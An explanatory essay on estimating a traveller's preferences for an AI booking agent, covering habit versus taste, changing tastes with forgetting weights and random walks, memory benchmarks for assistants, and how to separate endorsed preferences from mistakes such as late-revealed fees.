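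These last tests carry over poorly to travel. The products had been on the market for years, so shoppers had little left to learn about them, and a sign in a supermarket aisle saves only a few seconds of searching. But someone booking an unfamiliar route may have to compare several sites and may not know which trains are reliable.

### The choices before the record begins

The model needs the previous choice as an input, but for the first booking the record doesn't include one. The traveller may have been riding with X for years before the record starts, probably because they liked it. Heckman called this the initial conditions problem.

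Analysts have mostly used one of two shortcuts. One assumes that no habit existed at the first recorded purchase. The model then attributes that purchase entirely to taste, even if habit contributed, and the estimate of γ is too low. The other takes the first brand as given, as if the person had arrived at it by chance. If the person then buys it nine more times, the repetition looks like habit, and the estimate of γ is too high.

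Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, measured both errors on simulated shoppers whose γ averaged 1.0. The table gives the average estimates for 2,000 shoppers and the share of shoppers who ever left their first brand.

| Purchases per person | Ever left first brand | γ, assuming no habit at the start | γ, taking the first brand as chance | γ, corrected |
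|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.43 | 4.17 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.62 | 3.79 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 62% | 0.79 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 78% | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The errors last so long because γ can be learned only from people who switch, and many never do. The correction assumes that each person's choices had settled into a steady pattern before the record began. For every candidate set of tastes, it calculates how often the person would choose each brand in the long run, and uses those shares as the probabilities of the unseen starting point. With γ at 0.5, a traveller who values an hour at €24 takes train A on 44% of trips, and one who values it at €12 takes it on 62%. A record that opens with a booking on A is therefore evidence for the lower value.

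On the margarine data that Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi used, the shortcuts gave loyalty estimates of 0.67 and 3.10, and the corrected estimate was 1.14. Their original study assumed no initial habit, so it understated loyalty. Simonov and colleagues put the possible bias at a factor of 2 to 2.5, but the higher estimate here is 2.7 times the corrected one. A larger dataset of 1,829 households produced nearly the same three estimates.

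A developer can compare the two shortcuts as a quick check. If they roughly agree, the starting point doesn't matter much. In simulations without any habit, both came out close to zero. The check fails for people who seek variety and tend to avoid their last choice, as many do with restaurants. The correction also assumes a steady pattern, which is plausible for margarine purchases but not for a traveller who began commuting last month. For that traveller, though, the agent may have a record that starts with the first trip, when there was no habit to correct for.

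### A forced switch in bottled water

Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, found a real equivalent of the strike at X. Before a hurricane, people stock up on bottled water, popular brands run out, and some shoppers have to buy another. They followed 2,201 households that bought water regularly and also bought some around the time of one of 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017, and compared them with households far from the storms. If the last purchase affects the next one, some of the shoppers who had to switch should stay with the new brand.

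Levine and Seiler found no clear evidence that the hurricane had a lasting effect on which brands households bought. Normally about 66% of purchases repeated the previous brand, and this rate fell by 7.1 percentage points in the week of the hurricane. They then checked whether each household's first purchase after the storm was the brand it had bought before. In the second to fifth weeks, the share of households returning to their earlier brand was 1.0 percentage point higher than expected without a hurricane (95% confidence interval -1.0 to 3.3).

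They also fitted the standard choice model to bottled water purchases by a separate group of households and got an average γ of 1.23, somewhat higher than for margarine. That model predicted that the repeat rate would still be down 4.6 points over those four weeks, and 9.0 points in the first week. So for the same kind of product, the choice model shows clear habit while the hurricane estimate shows none, and the hurricane estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the model predicted.

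The initial conditions problem can't explain the gap, because Levine and Seiler used the corrected method of Simonov and colleagues. They suggest two other reasons. One is that the choice model relies on assumptions about how tastes vary between people and how the errors behave, and the hurricane test doesn't. The other concerns what makes people switch brands. A discount may come with an advertising campaign or a better place on the shelf, and if the campaign lasts several weeks, people will keep buying the discounted brand for reasons unrelated to having bought it before. This is a serious objection to the discount test in the margarine study, which could rule out private circumstances, since they are unconnected to the shop's prices, but not marketing that coincides with the discounts.

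Levine and Seiler did not observe empty shelves. But spending rose a week before people began to switch brands, as one would expect if shops took a few days to run out, and the brands they switched to were neither unusually cheap nor obscure.

The hurricane study is the stronger evidence of the two about the effect of a single purchase, because a storm switches people's brands regardless of what they like or what the shops are promoting. But its result does not rule out a habit built up over years, which could survive one interruption and lead shoppers back to their old brand just as taste would. A purchase that someone feels forced into may also affect later choices less than one they chose. Levine and Seiler mention an earthquake in Chile that kept two leading beer brands off the shelves for several weeks, after which those brands had lost market share. Longer disruptions may change what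 people like, or let them discover that they like something else.

A booking agent should therefore start with a prior for γ that includes zero and puts much of its weight on small positive values. When a strike or cancellation forces the traveller onto another train, the agent should mark that booking as forced and look closely at the next one the traveller chooses freely. Suppose the traveller was with X before the forced trip, and the agent considers two explanations equally likely: a taste that leads them to pick X 90% of the time, or a habit of repeating the last trip 82% of the time. If they return to X at the next free choice, the odds become five to one (90% to 18%) in favour of taste.

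### When doing nothing is also a choice

Inertia can be far more expensive when a contract renews automatically. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large American firm that replaced most of its health plans and required all employees to choose a new one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept the plan they had, even though its price could change a great deal. The choices of about 8,000 employees in the first year showed what they wanted without a default, and their choices in later years showed how much the default affected them.

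The clearest evidence comes from new employees. In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), a summary for general readers, Handel compares people who joined a firm in two successive years, about 1,500 in each group and nearly identical in age and other characteristics. Between those years, comprehensive cover became $2,000 more expensive relative to the alternatives. The later group chose at the new prices and mostly avoided it. Many in the earlier group already had it and kept it. Because the groups were so alike, a difference in taste is unlikely to explain this. Using a model that also allowed for health risk and risk aversion, Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

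People who switch from their usual option may still choose one listed near it. In *When Less is More*, Abaluck and Gruber (2022) studied school district employees in Oregon who could have saved $600 on average by moving to a cheaper plan. Those who switched were disproportionately likely to pick a plan close to their current one on the spreadsheet describing the plans. A habit term that applies only to the exact plan chosen last time would miss this, and an agent might mistake the effect of a plan's position for a preference for its features. Similarly, a traveller who switches from the 8:10 train to the one in the next row may have chosen it because of where it was listed.

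An agent that compared plans every year could save its delegator a lot of money, but the effect on everyone else is harder to predict. Handel calculated that if inertia at this firm fell by 75%, healthy employees would leave comprehensive cover, its price would rise, and hardly anyone would end up with it, for a net loss of more than $100 per family a year. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* reaches the opposite result for California's insurance exchange, where four firms dominate and a scheme compensates insurers for taking sicker customers. Removing inertia there would cut average premiums by 13.2% and leave people $902 a year better off. Both results show that savings calculated at today's prices may not last if agents become common, but neither is a reason for one person's agent to leave them in a bad plan.

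### Buying with the future in mind

So far, past choices have influenced later ones. Expectations about the future can also shape a choice, and they are another way to misread a record. Dynamic discrete choice models represent them by giving each option a value with two parts:

value of an option = utility now + d × expected value of the situation it leads to

The discount factor d lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the person cares about later. "Wait" is one of the options.

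Suppose the traveller looks at train B a week before a trip, sees a fare of €60 and closes the page. They may value the trip at well over €60 but be waiting for a lower fare. If they expect tomorrow's fare to be €40 or €60 with equal probability, and aren't worried about seats selling out, waiting saves them €10 on average. An ordinary logit model would count the closed page as evidence that the trip isn't worth €60 to them. The airline customers who paid more as they approached elite status were also looking ahead, since each flight brought them closer to later benefits.

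Stockpiling creates similar gaps. Someone who bought three kilos of coffee in a sale will buy none for weeks, and a grocery-shopping agent could mistake the gap for a loss of interest in coffee. A traveller with unused trips on a ten-trip pass may likewise stop buying single tickets. Dubé and colleagues point out that stockpiling affects the timing and quantity of purchases more than the choice of brand, and over 80% of the purchases in their data were of a single unit. They were more concerned that past prices may influence what shoppers expect to pay later, which would make those prices an imperfect guide to whether loyalty is real.

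A full dynamic model needs assumptions about what a person expected on every occasion, and one person's record rarely has enough evidence to support them. It is usually easier to record what the person already has. If the agent knows how many trips are left on the person's pass and when the last sale was, it can exclude the occasions when not buying is weak evidence about taste.

### Which part of a habit the agent should keep

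The traveller in the earlier example last took train A, and habit gives that train a €10 advantage. Train B is better by €4 on fare and time, so the traveller would probably book A again, while an agent that ignored the habit would book B. Which booking is right depends on the reason for the €10 advantage.

Perhaps the traveller came to like train A by using it. They know where the quiet seats are and which door opens nearest the exit. This is a taste as real as any other, even though it would never have arisen if they had started with B, and the agent should keep the full €10 and book A. (Whether they would endorse the habit on reflection is a separate matter.)

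Perhaps the traveller instead pressed "book again" to avoid reading the timetable. The agent reads it for them, so they no longer have that reason to choose A, and the agent should book B. The same applies when people repeat a choice to avoid filling in forms, finding passwords or tracking renewal dates. An agent that chose as if the traveller still had to make this effort would serve them badly, although it would predict their behaviour well. For example, software that imitated the failure of Handel's employees to fill in a form would not have helped them.

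Often the €10 is a mixture. The agent should book B if less than 40% of it would remain once the agent took over the work, because B's lead would then be larger than what remains of the habit. The agent can't infer that percentage from choices alone because, as Dubé and colleagues note, a model in which buying a brand makes people value it more predicts the same behaviour as one in which switching has a fixed cost.

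How a booking was made can help the agent separate habit from taste. A booking made after ten minutes of comparing trains is better evidence of taste than one made with a single click, and an automatic renewal is very weak evidence. The most useful bookings are those made when the traveller had to choose afresh, such as for a first trip on a new route or in the week after a timetable change. If the evidence is still unclear and the money matters, the agent can ask, "Do you like the 8:10, or is it just the one you always book?"

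Some switching costs remain no matter who books, and the agent should count them only once. Suppose €8 of the traveller's €10 habit is really a loyalty discount on train A that the record left out. If the agent enters the discounted fares and re-estimates the model, γ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, leaving €2 of habit. If it subtracts the discount from A's fare but keeps the old γ, it counts the discount twice and estimates the cost of leaving A at €18 instead of the true €10.

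The agent can also count a one-time cost too often. Suppose using B's company requires a €30 railcard, after which B is better by €4 on each trip. If the agent weighs the full €30 against the gain from a single trip, it will never switch from A, even though the traveller would gain €40 over ten trips. The agent should compare the card's price with the total gain over the trips the traveller is likely to make while the card is valid. Once the traveller has bought the card, the agent should leave the €30 out of later comparisons.

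## Following tastes that change

The models described so far treat a person's coefficients as fixed, so a booking from three years ago counts as much as one from last week. This makes the best use of the record if tastes stay the same, but if they change, the model averages the old tastes with the new ones, and its uncertainty about that average shrinks as choices accumulate.

Suppose the traveller has always chosen between the cheaper train A and the faster train B. They value an hour at €24 for the first 200 trips and at €12 for the next 200. If the agent already knows the price coefficient, a logit model fitted to all 400 bookings puts the value of an hour at about €18, with a standard error of €2. The plausible range, €14 to €22, excludes both the old taste and the new one. The estimate also changes more slowly when the record is long. After 200 bookings under the old taste, it takes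 another 200 to move the estimate halfway to the new one.

### What a run of unusual bookings can mean

This traveller normally takes A on 45% of trips. If they take it on eight of the last ten, the run could have several explanations, and the agent's right response depends on which one is correct.

The traveller may have discovered that they work well on trains, so a long journey no longer bothers them. That is a lasting change of taste, so the time coefficient should move to a new value and stay there.

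A traveller's choices may also have changed because their circumstances did. If a pay cut moves the price coefficient from −0.05 to −0.08, the traveller will pay €15 instead of €24 to save an hour, although they find an hour on a train as tedious as before. The agent should change only the price coefficient, and expect it to move back if the traveller's income recovers.

If most of the ten trips were holidays, the mix of trips has changed but the tastes haven't, so the agent needs separate coefficients for work and holiday travel. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, treats a preference as specific to a user, context, attribute and time. It found that assistants with file-based memory chose settings better but applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong.

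Finally, the run may be noise. Even with steady tastes, this traveller has about a 3% chance of taking A at least eight times in any ten consecutive trips. A hundred trips contain 91 overlapping stretches of ten, so on average two or three of them will contain such a run.

### Discounting old choices

The simplest remedy is to give each booking less weight as newer ones arrive. With a weight of 0.1 on each new choice, the agent tracks B's share of bookings as

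new share = 0.9 × old share + 0.1 × (1 if the newest booking is B, otherwise 0)

The newest booking has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. A booking's weight halves every ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 = 6.6 choices. To estimate coefficients from varied lists of trains, the agent multiplies each booking's log-probability by its weight.

A higher weight lets the agent adapt sooner but makes its estimates noisier. The table's last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated share for a traveller who steadily picks B 55% of the time.

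| Weight on the newest choice | Half-life of old evidence | Part of a change absorbed after 10 trips | Random error in B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 choices | 18% | 5 points |
| 0.05 | 14 choices | 40% | 8 points |
| 0.1 | 6.6 choices | 65% | 11 points |
| 0.3 | 1.9 choices | 97% | 21 points |

Suppose the traveller takes train A once because a friend is on it. With a weight of 0.1, this booking lowers the apparent value of an hour from €24 to about €20. With a weight of 0.3, the value falls to about €11, and the agent starts booking slow trains because of that one trip.

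Discounting assumes that age alone makes a booking obsolete and that every taste fades at the same rate. It also measures age in choices, so a half-life of 6.6 choices is about three weeks for someone who travels twice a week and more than a year for someone who travels every other month.

Giving older bookings less weight has a less obvious drawback when the agent also borrows from other people's choices. Relative to the newest booking, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to ten, so the traveller's own record never counts for more than ten bookings against the population average. For the unusual delegator who values an hour at €37, the estimate would stay at about €21 however long they used the agent, instead of rising as the record grew.

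### Drift, switching and sudden breaks

A random walk makes the assumption about change explicit. Each coefficient starts from its last value and takes a small random step before the next trip:

β(t) = β(t−1) + ε(t), with ε(t) ~ N(0, q)

The agent adds q to the variance of its belief before each trip, then updates on the booking by Bayes' rule. It can use a different q for each coefficient. If it adds q at regular calendar intervals instead of before each trip, it becomes less certain during a long gap in travel, as it should.

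Once the filter has settled, it behaves much like discounting. For a linear model with normal errors, w is the best weight for each new observation when q equals w²/(1 − w) times the noise variance of one observation. A single choice between A and B is a very noisy measurement of what an hour is worth, with a standard deviation of about €40, so a weight of 0.1 suits someone whose value of an hour typically moves by about €4 between trips, or €27 over 40 trips. Few people's tastes can change that much. A weight of 0.02 corresponds to about €5 over 40 trips, which seems a more reasonable starting point for a lasting taste.

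In a random walk, the coefficient has no tendency to return to its starting value. An autoregressive model adds that tendency, so it suits tastes that change because of a temporary circumstance, such as an injury.

A hidden Markov model suits a person who alternates between a few sets of tastes for reasons missing from the record, such as whether an employer is paying. Each hidden state has its own coefficients, and the model includes a probability of switching states between trips. If a state lasts ten trips on average, an agent that is certain of the state on one trip should be 90% sure that the same state holds on the next. When an earlier state returns, the agent can quickly reuse what it learned about that state, which discounting would have erased. But the method assumes that the same few states recur, and the agent needs enough bookings in each state to learn its coefficients.

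Change-point detection assumes instead that tastes stay constant until an abrupt break. The agent compares how well one set of coefficients fits the whole record with how well two sets fit it, one before the break and one after. If the evidence for a break is strong, the agent estimates current tastes mainly from the choices made after it. This works well after a clear event. It works badly when tastes drift, because the agent either misses the change or finds a string of breaks that never happened.

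### How quickly tastes move

In *Modeling preference evolution in discrete choice models*, Lachaab, Ansari and colleagues (2006) fitted a choice model with random-walk coefficients to 5,781 purchases by 300 American households over 91 months. The households chose among four brands of an unnamed household product. The average price coefficient moved from about −0.05 to −0.18. A drop in the noise in households' choices can't easily explain this change, because it would also have strengthened the response to promotions, which stayed roughly level. Models with fixed coefficients showed a nearly constant response to price.

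Differences between households still mattered more than change over time for explaining choices. Allowing for these differences raised the model's log marginal likelihood (a measure of fit that penalizes complexity) from −7,314 to −4,839, and adding change over time raised it to −4,529. But the price coefficient shifted by nearly twice its standard deviation between households, so an agent that learned someone's price sensitivity in the first year could have been badly wrong by the eighth.

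Lachaab and colleagues assumed that every household's coefficients moved in parallel with the average. The average household made only 19 purchases in nearly eight years, which left little data to estimate a separate path for each one. A developer can use such a study to set a plausible rate of drift, but not to tell which way one delegator's tastes are drifting.

One way to separate circumstances from taste is to study people who move. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010) combined the purchases of about 38,000 American households in 238 product categories with a survey of where the shoppers had lived. For each category, they measured the leading brand's share of purchases of the top two brands. When someone moved to another state, their own share immediately shifted about 60% of the way from the old state's share to the new state's. For example,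 if the leading brand had a 50% share in the old state and 80% in the new one, its share of the person's purchases would jump from 50% to about 68%.

The move immediately changed the prices, availability and advertising a person faced, but not their past experience. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore attribute the immediate 60% to circumstances and the remaining 40% to persistent preferences. That remainder took more than 20 years to halve and was still detectable after 50. In their model, past purchases build up a stock of attachment to a brand, which resembles the last-choice effect in the previous section but lasts longer. The influence of a purchase falls by 2.6% a year, so it halves in about 26 years.

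Most of the evidence for this long path comes from comparing people who had moved at different times, because only 226 people in the analysis had moved within the previous two years. Before moving, the most recent of these movers bought much like lifelong residents of their birth state, which supports the comparison. The slow decay also fits the hurricane study of bottled water.

An agent shouldn't copy the 2.6%. That figure measures how long experience shapes a taste, while a forgetting rate measures how long a booking remains good evidence of one, and choosing a brand of soup is very different from weighing travel times. Even so, 2.6% a year is far slower than the forgetting of an agent with a weight of 0.1, which discards more than 98% of the old evidence within a year for someone who takes 40 trips. The study also suggests that much of the apparent change in taste after a move is a response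 to new prices and options. An agent that has recorded the choice sets properly can predict that response without changing any coefficient.

Other preferences may change faster. For *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models notice changed preferences, 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

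That figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 70% for moves of at least one point and 7% for moves of at least four. Some of the movement must be noise in how people fill in a scale, and the calculation includes no comparison group without an event. The participants were mostly under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, the result suggests that most planned events leave most preferences roughly unchanged, so an agent shouldn't discard a record whenever a new event appears in the calendar.

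In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in social-media activity over 30 days. They classed 77% as reinforced by repeated engagement, 13% as fading, 8% as emerging and 1% as short bursts. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset mixes the activity of about ten similar people into each synthetic user, which probably blurs individual changes. Jiang and colleagues required a score of 20 from explicit actions such as likes, at one point each, to identify a lasting preference, but only 3 for a short-term intent.

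### A traveller with a baby

Suppose the traveller has booked 40 solo trips, valuing an hour saved on the train at €24, and then has a child. Half of their later trips are family visits with the baby, when they value an hour saved at €50. The other half are for client meetings, when they still value it at €24.

After ten trips of each kind on the usual route, an agent with fixed coefficients estimates that the traveller values an hour saved at about €28 on every trip. An agent that puts a weight of 0.1 on each new choice estimates about €34. Suppose the traveller then takes a different route, where the fast train saves an hour and costs €30 more. The first agent always books the slow train, even when the traveller has the baby and would prefer the fast one, while the second always books the fast train, even for client meetings, when the traveller would prefer the slow one. No forgetting rate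 solves this, because the traveller has two sets of tastes at once, one for each kind of trip.

The agent should instead record whether the baby is coming and let the time coefficient depend on it, with −0.020 per minute for trips alone and about −0.042 for trips with the baby. It then books the right train for both kinds of trip, and it can still use the 40 old bookings to choose trains for the client meetings.

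For the first family visit, the agent has no bookings with the baby to learn from, but it can use what other parents chose. If they value an hour at €20 more on average when travelling with a baby, with a standard deviation of €15, the agent should expect this traveller to value an hour at about €44. If the traveller then takes B on eight of their first ten family visits, the estimate rises to about €46. The extra €20 or so will change as the child grows, so the agent should let it drift faster than the coefficients for travelling alone.

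Sometimes the booking gives no sign of a baby. Suppose that every recent trip was in fact a family visit, and the traveller took B on nine of the last ten. That run is about 14 times as probable at €50 an hour as at €24. An agent that had put the chance that tastes changed ten trips ago at 10% should now put it at 62%. One piece of information about the traveller's life, such as an infant ticket, can change the estimate more than many further bookings. If an infant ticket had already raised the chance to 50%, the same ten bookings would bring it to 94%.

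A baby is also likely to affect tastes the traveller hasn't yet had occasion to show, such as how much they mind changing trains with a pram. When the agent learns of such an event but has no data from other parents, it can allow for a change in taste without assuming one by widening its uncertainty about the coefficients the event might affect. Suppose the agent knows the value of an hour to within a standard deviation of €6. Ten new bookings that reflect the €50 taste would get a weight of only about 12% in its next estimate. If it first widened the standard deviation to €20, they would get about 60%.

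### How assistants handle outdated preferences

Many assistants store what they know about a user as text and have no coefficients to update. In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues tested whether such assistants stop relying on a short-term preference after it expires, such as an interest in cruises once the user has finished planning one. GPT-5.5 scored 80% when it used a short profile of the user that it wrote and revised itself, 73% when it read the full history, and 57% when it used Mem0, a memory product that retrieves stored facts resembling the current request. It relied on the outdated preference in 51% of cases with Mem0 and 26% with the self-written profile.

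Retrieval can return an expired preference because it still resembles the request as closely as it ever did. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to invalidate stale memories, makes this point and adds that such memories may still be valid as history. A booking agent should likewise keep old bookings with their dates, even when it no longer uses them to choose today's train, so that it can recover the old tastes if the traveller goes back to them.

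In the harder cases, the user mentions an event but not the preference it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning that person's commute for next week should not suggest cycling. The best model tested answered 55% of 1,200 such questions correctly.

Li and colleagues tested whether models follow changing preferences, using simulated users with six months of conversation. For each question, a model had to choose which of five replies best suited the user's current preferences. If a preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies matched the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would match the old preference. The rate was higher than that for all 25 models and averaged 29.2%.

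That average is weaker evidence than it seems. Three language models generated the test conversations, and nearly all the excess came from those generated by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two. The tested models were also only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so much of their difficulty had nothing to do with updating.

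In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had evidently read about the event behind each change without working out what it meant for the preference. People can usually make that inference. Given the old preference and the user's account of the event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

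Searching the history by keyword didn't help. A standard keyword search retrieved the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. Someone describing a new job has no reason to use the words that later appear in a question about a preference.

There is less evidence about agents that carry out tasks. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes ten tasks in which a user's recent choices depart from an older pattern. For example, a user who mostly took window seats has consistently chosen the aisle in recent months. The best agent completed 48% of the benchmark's 130 tasks, but that score mostly reflects difficulties other than changing tastes.

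For the train traveller, the language model can look for events in messages and tickets and propose which coefficients each might affect, while ordinary code still makes the updates. Models do much better when someone states the change, so the agent should also make it easy for the traveller to write "we travel with a baby now", and should store that sentence with its date and the coefficients it affects.

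## Moving from what people chose to what they would endorse

A choice model can predict someone's behaviour perfectly and still be a poor guide to what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A logit model fitted to this person's past choices would correctly put the probability that they smoke tomorrow close to 1. An agent that bought them cigarettes on that evidence would be helping them do something they wish they didn't do.

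A traveller may regret paying a fee they hadn't noticed, or booking a 6 a.m. train because they were too optimistic about getting up early. To tell such bookings from the ones the traveller would stand by, the agent has to separate the traveller's goals from their mistakes.

### Why choices alone are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough by itself to determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, and every pair (p, R) with p(R) = π fits the observations equally well.

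Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because for each one, some planner produces π. Suppose a traveller picks train B (€60, 90 minutes) over train A (€40, 150 minutes) with probability 0.55. They may want cheap, fast trains and choose fairly well, they may have no preferences and just book this way, or they may want to waste time and money and choose badly. The logit formula allows the last explanation. If the coefficients are +0.05 per euro and +0.02 per minute, and the rationality parameter β is −1 instead of 1, every choice probability stays the same. The value of an hour is still €24, but an agent that believed this version would look for the slowest and most expensive train.

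More data can't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy. Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, so Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether that would help. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are about as short as the shortest one that fits, and reversing all the signs in a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length. They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people plausibly want and what counts as roughly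 rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions.

The assumptions may not have to be strong, because the theorem allows every conceivable planner and hardly any of them are credible. If we assume only that the traveller does better than chance by their own standards, β must be positive, which rules out the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will settle the rest. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives an encouraging result for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, in which a person has to trade one kind of error against another. Under certain conditions, an observer can learn the exact trade-off even from someone who doesn't decide optimally, and this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain.

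Evidence about how a person reached a decision also narrows the possibilities. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the better one. The call fits both explanations, but it would be easier to tell which is right if we knew whether she had judged Bob's hand from the cards or from his confident manner. A booking agent can similarly record which prices the traveller saw, how long they compared trains and whether they cancelled later. The agent still needs assumptions to interpret these facts, but the traveller can read them and object.

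### A fee at the checkout

Suppose company X lists a ticket for €40, and company Y sells an otherwise identical ticket, for a train at the same time, for €48 with all fees included. The traveller picks X's ticket, and a €10 booking fee then appears at the checkout, bringing the price to €50. In a model that has only the final prices, this choice would suggest that the traveller doesn't much mind paying €2 more for the same journey.

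The error grows with repetition. Suppose half of the traveller's bookings are of this kind, and in the other half the prices of €40 and €48 are final. A traveller with a price coefficient of −0.05 who compares listed prices takes the €40 ticket 60% of the time in both halves. A logit model fitted to the final prices estimates that coefficient at about −0.035. If the time coefficient is still −0.02 per minute, an hour appears to be worth €34 instead of €24, and the agent will buy fast trains that the traveller considers too expensive. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the same pattern in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative ads and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

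Entering the listed fares, as recommended earlier, brings the estimate back to −0.05. The agent should then learn from the prices the traveller saw but choose using the prices the traveller will pay. If it used listed prices for both, it would predict the traveller's next booking well but overlook the same fee when booking.

The traveller's last click may not have been a mistake, since the full €50 was on the screen by then. If going back to buy the other ticket takes five minutes, and the traveller values those minutes as much as minutes on a train, the time is worth €2, which is exactly what going back saves. The late fee had its effect earlier, when the traveller chose which ticket to take to the checkout. The agent can go back without using the traveller's time, so it has no reason to copy either decision.

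An experiment with several million people shows that showing fees only at the checkout changes what people buy. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses the experiment, which ran on StubHub, a ticket resale site. StubHub had included all fees in its listed prices since January 2014. In August 2015, it randomly chose half of its American users and hid the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, from them until the checkout. These users spent about 21% more than the others and were 14% more likely to buy a ticket, according to a summary of the study on the website Deceptive Patterns. These figures imply that the average buyer paid about 6% more per ticket. Blake and colleagues estimate that at least 28% of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive tickets.

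Because StubHub assigned users at random, differences in taste can't explain these results. Many users evidently noticed the fee, since those who saw it late were more likely to leave at the checkout or go back to look at other tickets. Experienced users were also affected, but less. After the experiment, StubHub began showing the fee late across the whole site. The experiment can't identify which purchases were mistakes, though, and some of the people who spent more also got better seats.

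### Five approaches to the same ticket

The agent can take the booking at face value. The traveller saw the full price and paid it, and perhaps nobody is better placed to judge. This approach needs no theory of error and gives the agent's designer little room to substitute their own taste. The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang also gives it some support, since past choices there were a slightly better guide than written instructions. But if the same traveller usually buys the €48 ticket when both full prices are in view, their choices conflict, and taking all of them at face value doesn't tell the agent which ticket to buy.

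In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) still use choices to judge a person's welfare, but add a way to handle such conflicts. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the setting that may affect the person's choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on their behalf, such as when a fee is shown. Roughly, one option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If the traveller buys Y's ticket when the fee is shown early and X's when it is shown late, neither is unambiguously chosen over the other.

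An analyst can then discard choices the person made while misunderstanding the options. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made under such a misunderstanding that contradicts the person's choices under better conditions. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. We can tell that these visitors don't want to be hit by a car because they behave differently when they are paying attention to the traffic. If the agent discards the bookings with late fees, only the choices of the €48 ticket remain, so it reaches the right answer using only the traveller's own choices.

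The word "never" is too strict for real records. A traveller with a price coefficient of −0.05 would take the €50 ticket about 48% of the time even with both full prices in view, because small unrecorded differences between the trains usually matter more than €2. An agent therefore has to compare how often the traveller makes each choice under each condition. This goes beyond what Bernheim and Rangel propose, since they see conceptual problems in simply following the more common choice. Someone also has to decide which conditions are suspect. A fee revealed late is an easy case. Hunger is harder, because Bernheim and Rangel treat it as changing what is good for a person rather than distorting their judgement.

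Researchers can keep the suspect choices and use an explicit model of bias to try to explain how the error produced them. Evans and colleagues model people who discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward by 1 + d if it arrives after d days. Such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In one of their examples, someone eats at a doughnut shop on two days and on a third takes a long detour, away from the doughnut shop, to a vegetarian café. A model without the bias infers that they prefer doughnuts. The model with the bias explains the detour as an effort to avoid temptation, and gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. When 50 people judged the same three episodes, 27 of them (54%) agreed that the person prefers the café, which is weak evidence that most people would draw this inference.

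For the late fee, a bias model needs only one extra parameter:

V = −0.05 × (listed price + a × fee)

The share of the fee that the traveller takes into account when picking a ticket is a. At a = 0 the traveller takes X's ticket 60% of the time, and at a = 1 they take it 48% of the time. The agent estimates a from the record, then sets it to 1 when it chooses for the traveller. This method uses every booking, but the agent would need about 65 bookings with late fees to distinguish a = 0 from a = 1 with reasonable confidence, even if it already knew the price coefficient. So a developer would have to estimate a from many people's purchases and use that as the starting point for each person. If every seller adds the same percentage, the agent can't estimate a from any record, because ignoring a 15% fee has the same effect on choices as caring slightly less about the full price.

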